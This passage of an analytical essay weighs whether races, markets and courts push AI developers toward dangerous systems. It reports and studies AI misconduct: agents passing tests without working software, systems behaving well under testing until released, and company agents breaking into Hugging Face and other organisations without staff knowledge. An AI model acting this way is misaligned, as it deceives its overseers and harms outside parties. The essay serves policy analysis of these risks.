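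The risk of disaster does not affect the company's decision because it is the same whether the company stays or leaves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, and argues that fear of a rival moving first will dominate both sides' choices. But this holds only if adding another company does not change the risk. In the example, if the tenth company's presence pushed the others to hurry and raised the risk from 20 to 21 percent, staying would be worth about minus 181 and the company would do better to leave. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues themselves find that more companies mean more risk, so each company's effect on the others matters a great deal.

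If a company convincingly commits to going slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. UChicago Harris adds that a cautious public project could have a similar effect. Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but they can also make it safer when there are only a few companies, because the companies can then work on both speed and safety.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

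People who think an AI race is inevitable often describe it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by building regardless of what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither built. An agreement to stop would then be fragile, because each side would want to break it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the risk of disaster is low. The essay assumes two equally matched sides and assigns a value of 100 to winning, minus 100 to losing to a successful rival and minus 900 to a disaster.

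| What happens | Result for one side, 5% risk of disaster | Result for one side, 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and its rival does not | +50 | −100 |
| Its rival builds and it does not | −140 | −260 |
| Both build | −45 | −180 |

At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, each side does better to build no matter what its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, each side does better to build if its rival builds, and to hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. An agreement not to build can last in a stag hunt, because a side that trusts the other to keep it has no reason to cheat.

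The crossover is the risk at which building alone has an expected value of zero. If disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, that risk is 1/(1 + k), which is 10 percent when disaster is nine times as bad and 1 percent when it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, which would be at or past the crossover even if disaster were only nine times as bad.

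A commenter objected that the gain from winning might be at least as large as the loss from disaster for someone who hoped superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person loses 40 years of life in a disaster and gains 1,360 from success, so the expected gain exceeds the expected loss at any risk below 97 percent. A leader who thought like this would be in a prisoner's dilemma at almost any level of risk. The essay's author replied that government leaders, at least, mostly don't take life extension into account.

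Even in a stag hunt, each side will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. At a 20 percent risk of disaster, holding back is the better choice if the other side is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If losing were as bad as a disaster, that figure would rise to 80 percent. The fear of losing therefore makes each side demand more proof that the other is complying, but it doesn't rule out an agreement.

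The essay assumes that only the first AI to arrive can cause a disaster. If the second could cause one too, each extra builder would add to the danger, and if the risk were high enough, it would be best not to build even if a rival did. Grace (2023) makes a related argument in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, that the comparison with an arms race, which one side can win, is misleading because the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

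### What governments fear

Governments have military reasons to race, apart from any expected revenue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence impenetrable. Either would threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, on which its security depends. A government that feared this might accept more danger from its own AI than any company would.

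Some people doubt that such an advantage is realistic. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it gives a lasting lead. But a government may act on the fear without being sure, because wrongly dismissing it seems so dangerous.

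American officials have described the danger of losing the AI race in nearly absolute terms. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explaining in September why the United States can't pause when China won't. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he said. Taken literally, that makes losing infinitely bad, so in the stag hunt a country would be justified in holding back only if it were certain that its rival would too.

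*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that governments which took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. He therefore called a safety treaty "fanciful". His argument is strongest if a short lead is decisive and the risk of disaster is low. It is weaker if the risk is high, because a country that is months ahead would then mostly be the first to have an accident.

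Rendall and colleagues worry that the race will create the threat it responds to, because each country's defensive steps alarm the others (a *security dilemma*). AI makes this worse because inspectors can't measure AI capabilities as easily as they can count missiles. Two governments may look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. In the race model, companies are more careful when they don't know a rival's ability, but a government that can't tell whether its rival is building at all may assume that it is.

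That assumption can be wrong. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. China's president, Xi Jinping, has also spoken publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, according to the LessWrong essay. Neither is proof of what China would do, and a government planning to race would have reason to hide it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too, so a country can't treat its rival's behaviour as fixed. Suppose each government would hold back if it thought the other at least 44 percent likely to do the same. The United States puts the chance at 10 percent, so it races. China might have held back, but now that its rival is racing, it does better to race as well. American officials would then see what they had expected, and couldn't tell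 that China might have chosen differently.

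## Whether customers, investors and courts make dangerous systems unprofitable

Companies would be much less likely to race to build dangerous AI if it sold badly. Critics of the incentive argument can say that an AI that doesn't do what its owner wants is a bad product. Companies that build misaligned systems would then lose customers to companies that build aligned ones, investors would follow the customers, and courts would make careless companies pay for any damage. If that is right, the fourth premise is false, because building a dangerous system is unprofitable.

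### Misalignment as a fault in the product

Carlsmith accepts much of this. If developers can't give a house-cleaning robot the right objectives, he writes, we should expect companies to have trouble making a profitable one, rather than lots of robots killing people's cats. GPT-3 had a milder version of the problem. It had learned a good deal about basic medicine, but users found it hard to get that knowledge out, partly because OpenAI had trained it to predict text rather than to be useful. Anyone who wanted to sell the knowledge first had to make the model better at doing what people asked.

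Unsafe products can also be very expensive for their makers. Carlsmith cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed society. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, so companies have their own reasons to control it.

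The objection is strongest for hard goals. An agent running a ten-year cancer programme would spend large sums and make thousands of decisions that nobody checked, so its buyer would need to trust it far more than a chatbot's buyer does. Customers should therefore pay more for alignment as the work gets more ambitious.

Customers seem to punish disobedience that they notice. The programmer who writes the blog Tech Trenches, a critic of Anthropic, reports going back to Claude Opus 4.5 because version 4.6 stopped following instructions within weeks. That is one customer's account, but it fits Mowshowitz's explanation of why Anthropic's growth slowed over the summer.

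Carlsmith replies that customers reject only systems that visibly misbehave. He expects even careless companies to test a system extensively before releasing it. But good behaviour in tests doesn't show how a system will behave in every situation after release, and a system that could achieve its objectives more easily once released would have a reason to behave well until then.

He compares such systems to chimpanzees genetically engineered to be smarter than people. The chimps live in a laboratory and design vaccines and cancer cures in exchange for food and entertainment. They don't care about helping people, and would seize power if it got them more food. They would still be extremely useful, and their customers would have no complaints until the chimps found a better way to get food. It would become hard to resist using them during a pandemic, or when a rival was already using them to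 win an election.

Companies therefore have an incentive to sell AI that behaves well wherever customers can check. The objection succeeds if properly aligning a system is the easiest way to achieve that. But if it is easier to train a system that only appears aligned, the same incentive will lead companies to do that instead.

### A model in which prices restrain the AI

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines whether prices could restrain an AI agent that its owner can't control. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the views in the paper are his own.

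In his model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses part of it for useful work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without writing software that works. The owner knows the agent will do this but cannot prevent it. The owner then hires workers, who produce goods with the help of the useful AI. The agent's objective combines the firm's expected profit with a score from the unauthorised task, and it diverts capacity until

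m × Π<sub>a</sub> = ψ / (b<sub>0</sub> + b)

On the left, Π<sub>a</sub> is the profit from one more unit of useful capacity, and m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after allowing for the chance of a disaster. On the right, b is the capacity the agent diverts, ψ is the weight its objective gives to the score, and b<sub>0</sub> sets how quickly the agent's gain from further diversion shrinks. When the condition holds, the last unit of capacity is worth the same to the agent in either use. If useful work were worth more, the agent would divert less.

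Prices restrain the agent through the left side. When agents everywhere divert more capacity, less useful AI is left, so each remaining unit becomes more valuable. Firms also want fewer workers at the going wage, so wages fall, which makes the remaining AI more profitable still. With Pinter's illustrative figures, halving useful capacity would make another unit 59 percent more valuable if wages stayed the same, and 74 percent more valuable once they fell.

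Shared risk weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that a common disaster becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity, and that it destroys income but doesn't affect the agents' scores. In his illustration, the disaster wipes out 99 percent of everyone's income. If agents divert 10 percent of capacity, the probability of disaster is 39 percent, which cuts the expected value of useful work by about 39 percent. Useful capacity also becomes scarcer, but this raises the value of useful work by only 9 percent. Every agent therefore has less reason to do useful work and diverts more capacity.

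The same economy can end up in very different states as a result, because agents divert little when they expect little diversion and a lot when they expect enough of it to wipe out profits. The table gives the three possible outcomes in Pinter's illustration, with the other columns calculated from his formulas.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of the disaster | Output before any disaster | Income people can expect |
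|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| 35% (unstable) | 83% | 92% | 17% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% | 1.5% |

Output and income are percentages of what they would be with no diversion and no risk. The middle outcome is unstable because a small error in what agents expect would grow until the economy reached one of the others.

Small changes in the agents' objectives can greatly change how much they divert. In the illustration, ψ is 0.023. If it were 0.020 or less, agents could divert nothing, so an agent can have a misaligned objective without acting on it. If ψ rose above about 0.027, an increase of less than a fifth, only the outcome with very high diversion would remain. Shortly before that happened, a company might see its agents divert 3 percent of their capacity and find little cause for alarm.

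Pinter then lets owners choose how much AI capacity to install. Each owner accounts for diversion by their own agent but takes wages and the risk of disaster as given. When all owners expand, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. The extra diversion makes disaster more likely, which encourages still more diversion. In one example, the last unit of capacity costs an owner 0.200 and brings the owner the same amount, but it is worth only 0.141 to society. People would be better off with 14 percent less AI. As long as the feedback from shared risk isn't too strong, a small coordinated cut always helps in this version of the model, so the restraint from prices doesn't stop owners from investing too much.

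With two industries, private investment can also be too low in one of them. In Pinter's example, consumers buy software together with devices, and the software agents divert 61 percent of their capacity while the device agents divert almost none. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work in software then earns more, so the agents there divert less. An extra unit of capacity for devices reduces total diversion by 0.021 units, while an extra unit for software raises it by 0.634. Device makers ignore the benefit to everyone else, so they install too little.

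A small tax on AI in software makes people better off, while the same tax on devices makes them worse off. A tax on both helped in all 27 variations Pinter tried. The case for more investment in devices, however, disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

Owners can also pay to verify their agents' work, for example with hidden tests. Extra verification does not always help, because it makes firms more productive, which raises wages and partly restores the incentive to divert. Moving a little money from computing capacity to verification lowers the risk without lowering output.

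Pinter's central estimate is reassuring, but it rests on values suggested by language models. He asked four of them, three times each, to imagine 10,000 software firms over one year and suggest values for his model's main parameters. Their central answers imply that agents would divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity, that the yearly chance of a disaster destroying at least 5 percent of output would be between 0.1 and 1.3 percent, and that the economy would have only one possible outcome. But the low level of diversion was largely an input from the language models, which were assessing systems much like themselves. Two of the 36 more detailed scenarios they suggested implied a 68 and an 83 percent chance of disaster. As a possible next step, Pinter suggests estimating the model from data on what agents actually do.

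The model also differs from the market that the objection describes. Its firms can't produce anything without AI, so they never stop using a bad agent, and they can't switch to a better supplier. Pinter mentions switching as a further restraint that researchers could study. The model may therefore understate what customers can do. But it also favours the objection by assuming that agents care about the firm's profit. If an agent's objective gave no weight to profit, price changes would not affect its behaviour.

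### What customers and investors cannot see or do not suffer

A customer can punish only the misbehaviour it finds out about. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one job out of a million. A customer that gives it 1,000 jobs a year has about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing this happen in any year, so it has little reason to change supplier. If the agent has a million such customers, it will still cause about 1,000 harmful incidents a year. Reporters or researchers may notice a pattern that no single customer could, but there may be none to find if the agent misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught.

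Customers may also be losing some of their ability to check AI systems. Mills reports that the newest models reveal less about how they reach their answers, and that it will be extremely hard to review the actions of thousands of partly autonomous agents in real time.

Other misbehaviour is visible but harms people who aren't customers. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without any OpenAI employee directing them or, for several days, knowing about it. Someone using ChatGPT to write letters that week lost nothing. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Even the full $100 million is less than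 one day's revenue at the rate OpenAI reportedly reached in October.

Finally, customers and investors mostly learn from repeated failures. Airlines cancelled orders for the 737 MAX after planes crashed, and they could do this because the crashes left most of the world unharmed. Carlsmith contrasts a plane crash, where the damage is contained, with the escape of an engineered virus, which becomes harder to stop as it spreads. He thinks AI systems seeking power would be more like the virus.

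A company's record gives almost no warning of a serious failure if the first one is also the last. A developer whose systems had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 90 percent chance of a clean record after ten years. With that record, it would look the same to customers and shareholders as a developer whose systems were safe.

### Harm larger than the company

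In principle, courts could solve the problem of harm to outsiders by making developers pay for it. Mills reports that President Trump, among others, points to civil or criminal liability as a reason to expect a safe future for AI. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, since any harm beyond that costs it nothing more.

At the end of November, Anthropic had a market value of nearly $1.42 trillion, according to the German investment report *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). Reports of its debut gave higher figures, but using $2 trillion would change little. Suppose a company worth that much can release a model that would add $20 billion to its value but has a 1 percent chance of causing a major accident. Suppose also that courts always make the company pay for the damage, up to everything it has.

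| Harm from the accident | Expected harm | Expected loss to the owners | Owners' expected gain from release | Expected gain to everyone, owners included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | +$19 billion | +$19 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $14.2 billion | +$5.8 billion | −$80 billion |
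| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $14.2 billion | +$5.8 billion | −$980 billion |

In this example, liability works perfectly for accidents that cost up to about $1.4 trillion, because the owners bear the whole cost. If an accident could cost more than that, they still expect to gain $5.8 billion, no matter how much more.

If the disaster were human extinction, the eight billion lives lost would be worth $80,000 trillion at the American figure of $10 million per life that Jones uses. That is more than 50,000 times what the company is worth. The owners would release the model as long as the chance of disaster was below 1.4 percent, even though, counting everyone's lives, the release would be a mistake at any risk above one in four million. The owners would also have their own lives to think about, but as Grace's examples show, that may not be enough to stop them.

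In practice, victims could collect far less than $1.42 trillion. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments come to less than a tenth of that amount. Most of a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect it to earn, and those expectations would collapse after a disaster. Lawmakers could require developers to buy insurance, so that they paid for the risk in advance. But an insurer can't pay out more than it has either, so its premiums wouldn't reflect most of the damage from the largest disasters.

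Criminal law can deter people with little personal stake in a company, and an executive may fear prison more than a fall in the share price. But this only works if courts still exist, and they might not after an AI takeover.

Liability could still reduce the risk of catastrophe indirectly. If the same weaknesses cause both small and large accidents, a company that fixes them to avoid ordinary lawsuits also makes a disaster less likely. The break-ins of 2026 suggest the causes may overlap somewhat, since better containment of test systems would guard against both kinds of accident. But liability gives a company no reason to pay for precautions that help only against the largest accidents.

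### Sales and share prices after the 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 offer a rough test of how customers and investors react to misbehaviour that becomes public. OpenAI reportedly told investors in October, three months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, that its revenue growth had sped up. So the attack didn't drive away enough customers to stop the company growing. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, which may have attracted more customers than the attack put off. OpenAI was also trying to raise money when it made the claim.

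Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter when it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Customers might have been reacting to the disclosure, but unpopular models, a strong competitor or the summer holidays could each explain the slowdown instead. Sales seem to have kept rising afterwards. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German investment report, cites an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, up from an annualised average of $67.8 billion over the previous quarter.

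Neither company's shares traded publicly in July, so there is no share price from which to judge investors' immediate reaction. Investors still bought shares in Anthropic less than four months later, when it raised $81 billion. The break-ins may have lowered the price some of them paid, but a sell-off in technology shares that autumn hides any such effect.

Some companies responded to the Hugging Face attack by setting out to build more AI. Perrigo reports that within days of the news, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed an alliance to develop open-source AI tools for defending against cyberattacks. Many of the same companies signed a letter urging the US government not to ban AI models that anyone can download. A frightening accident can increase demand for AI products, at least when some of them offer protection against others.

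Anthropic's share price provides more direct evidence, though of how investors respond to caution rather than misbehaviour. On November 30, the company said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him describing it as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The shares rose about 7 percent that morning and closed up 15.9 percent, adding about $190 billion to the company's value.

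If investors had thought that the delay would make Anthropic lose its lead, the share price should have fallen. But too much else happened that day to conclude that investors reward caution. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced the funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports rumours over the preceding weekend that the company had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown. There was also speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations.

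The shares were volatile anyway. In the five days before the announcement they had traded as low as $73.85, and they closed that Monday at $106.45. *Anthropic-Aktie* concludes that outsiders cannot say what caused the jump.

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus, five weeks earlier, that it had chosen to delay training a new model by more than a month. This appears to be the same delay. The prospectus listed it among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

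Even if investors welcomed the announcement, they may not have valued safety for its own sake. They may have expected a cautious company to face less trouble from regulators, which would be a financial reward for caution. Or they may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model will be extraordinarily powerful. In that case the price rose because Anthropic seemed close to building something dangerous, which would count against the objection. Tech Trenches suspects that AI companies benefit from this kind of publicity and notes that their warnings have often come out near a product launch or fundraising event, though the author admits having no proof that anyone planned the timing.

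The delay also cost Anthropic little in the short term. The company had released new models in September and again on November 9, so the products it was selling that quarter arrived on schedule. A delay that left customers with an outdated model for six months while a rival sold a better one would be a much stronger test of how much investors will pay for safety.

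## Whether developers and governments hold back valuable systems

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back AI systems that they could have sold or started to build. How much this counts against the argument's fifth premise, that nothing else stops the builder, depends on the kind of restraint.

A developer can postpone a system, restrict access to it, or never build it. Postponing is consistent with the argument's conclusion, which says only that developers will "eventually" build AI that could cause a catastrophe if misaligned. Restricting access may keep an existing system below the danger threshold for as long as the restriction holds. The conclusion would be false only if everyone able to build such dangerous AI held back permanently.

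A developer that delays a system until it knows how to align it might wait forever if nobody finds out how. If somebody does, the developer builds an aligned system, and the argument's conclusion comes true in a fairly harmless form.

### What companies held back in 2026

The costs in the table are the companies' own descriptions.

| What the company held back | For how long | Stated cost | What it released around then |
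|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of its Mythos-class models | February to June | "A significant chunk of a several-month model lead" | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September, with no end date given | "A real competitive cost" | GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor came out within eight weeks | No figure | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
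| Anthropic: training of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | A "very substantial" delay | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |

Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. According to Amodei's account in Constantin (2026), *I take responsibility*, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but waited until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking, to offer them to everyone. Until then the only outside users were partners working on cyber defence, about 50 organisations according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* Anthropic's own staff also had access, as Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* reports. The company therefore gave up four months of wider sales but kept the model's help with its own work.

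Outsiders could check some of the evidence that the model was dangerous, but not what withholding it cost Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, took Anthropic's word on the danger, partly because the company had demonstrated many of the flaws it found and the largest technology firms were cooperating. Big Technology asks whether the talk of danger covered for a shortage of computing power, in which case withholding the model would have cost Anthropic very little.

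The restriction was also imperfect. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Constantin reports that by October, Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay may have been worthwhile because it gave defenders a head start of some months, but it couldn't stop others from gaining similar abilities.

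OpenAI stopped work more than once. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. A pause in September went further. OpenAI's November 30 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, mentions that pause but not how long it lasted or what it cost. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused 25 percent of its production engineering projects during a push to improve security.

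KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. By November 19 it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz put level with Anthropic's best model on one broad index and three points behind on another. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much ground. An AI that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so replacing it could equally have been ordinary quality control or a sacrifice for safety.

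Anthropic's November delay concerns *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* adds that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling these setbacks "costly delays". Postponing internal use is stronger evidence of restraint than pausing releases, because the company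 gives up the model's help with research as well as its sales.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. But the author believes the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's evaluators, who began working inside Anthropic this autumn, could in principle check such claims.

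If an AI company leads its rivals by three months, delaying a training run by six weeks uses up half its lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a delay by Anthropic would put off the arrival of dangerous AI by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue in the meantime. Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the true delay is slightly longer. A company acting alone can therefore lose much of its lead while adding very little safety.

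Earlier delays were also temporary. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. In February 2025, safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic spent nearly a week testing the model, even though it was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. The tests showed that the model was less capable than feared. Both models then went on sale. In all these cases the company has released the model or built a successor, or says that it will once it is satisfied.

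Most researchers place the models in these cases below the danger threshold, so the cases don't show what a company would do with a system above it. A company that accepts a four-month delay to prevent hacking might accept a much longer one to prevent a catastrophe. But a more capable system would also be worth more, and a rival's head start would be more frightening.

### Promises that gave way

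Some evidence suggests that developers will not hold back valuable systems. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, and early versions said the company would pause if it lacked them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that a rewrite in February 2026 dropped this promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have such a lead.

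Race models would predict this rewrite, but nine months later Anthropic delayed its training run even though no promise required it to. Its restraint now depends on what management thinks at the time.

Critics had already noticed an earlier change to the policy. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define the safeguards for its fourth level of risk by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 as a level-three model without having defined those safeguards in the detail it had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 document outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

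OpenAI's rules resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability. It also requires them during development if the capability is "Critical", meaning that it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. Rules like these set conditions a company must meet before going further, but don't permanently rule out any system.

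In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published a list of nine things Anthropic had done that looked to him like racing. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) says they included computing deals worth $500 billion, a team designing its own chips, and giving Claude the lead on 26 percent of its AI research. Calvin thought that if OpenAI had done the same, Anthropic's staff would have cited it as proof of greed. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying Mythos and adopting strict biological safeguards that rivals use as a selling point against it. Both lists can be accurate, because Anthropic gives up revenue at particular moments while spending heavily to stay at the frontier.

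The companies' rivals have kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. It also quotes Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, as saying "We called for pacing, not pausing". Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a fatalistic belief in the industry that if people can invent something, somebody eventually will.

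### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has long relied on what he calls a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company puts pressure on the others to copy it. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few such messages those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

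In his November essay he proposes a law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
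4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. The government would block models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day version as an experiment, which exempts safety research.

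Suppose the next model takes 12 months of research at the current model's pace, and a newly trained model works twice as fast. If the company uses the new model at once, it finishes in six months. If it has to wait two months, the old model does two months' worth of the work first, and the new one does the remaining ten in five, so the project takes seven months. In general the wait adds

w × (1 − 1/s)

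months, where w is the length of the wait and s is the new model's speed-up, provided the project outlasts the wait. If the new model worked ten times as fast, the same two-month wait would stretch the project from 1.2 months to 3. So the rule barely slows a company whose AI adds little to research, and slows it a great deal once AI is doing most of the work. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

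By the same formula, a two-month wait sets back the company with the tenfold speed-up by 1.8 months and the company with the twofold speed-up by one month, so it helps laggards catch up with the leader. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of wanting to catch up this way. Others make the opposite complaint, that the rules protect the companies already in front. Tech Trenches argues that a company as rich as Anthropic can afford testers and evaluators far more easily than a newcomer can. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei said nothing about restraining the officials who could block a model.

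Anthropic's 14-day rule depends on the company's own judgement of which work counts as safety research. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay mentions no one who would check the 14 days or publish a log of them, and that he argues in it against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves.

Anthropic's lobbying has been more cautious than the essay. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. After the leak, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the provision on state rules, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go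 further than any federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes him as saying that companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

In its statement, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposes that society limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It also proposes that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. This is the closest either company has come to promising never to build something, although the commitment would apply only until OpenAI thinks it can keep control.

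OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, and lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on November 22. The third column assumes natural logarithms.

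| Model or range | Logarithm of perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they have, for example, a better way to monitor what models are thinking. A limit set slightly wrong could miss an important change, because the model that solved open problems is only about 0.06 to 0.08 away from the next range on this scale, no more than the distance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

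A developer could also stay within the perplexity limit and still build a more dangerous system because, as Pachocki acknowledges, letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Developers use different data to measure perplexity. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its own internal code.

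OpenAI wants the companies to agree on standards, whereas Amodei wants a law. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's statement names nobody to verify compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limit. An agreement among competitors can also create legal problems, which is why, Amodei wrote in September, some of the most useful forms of coordination would need the government's support.

### Whether one country can slow down alone

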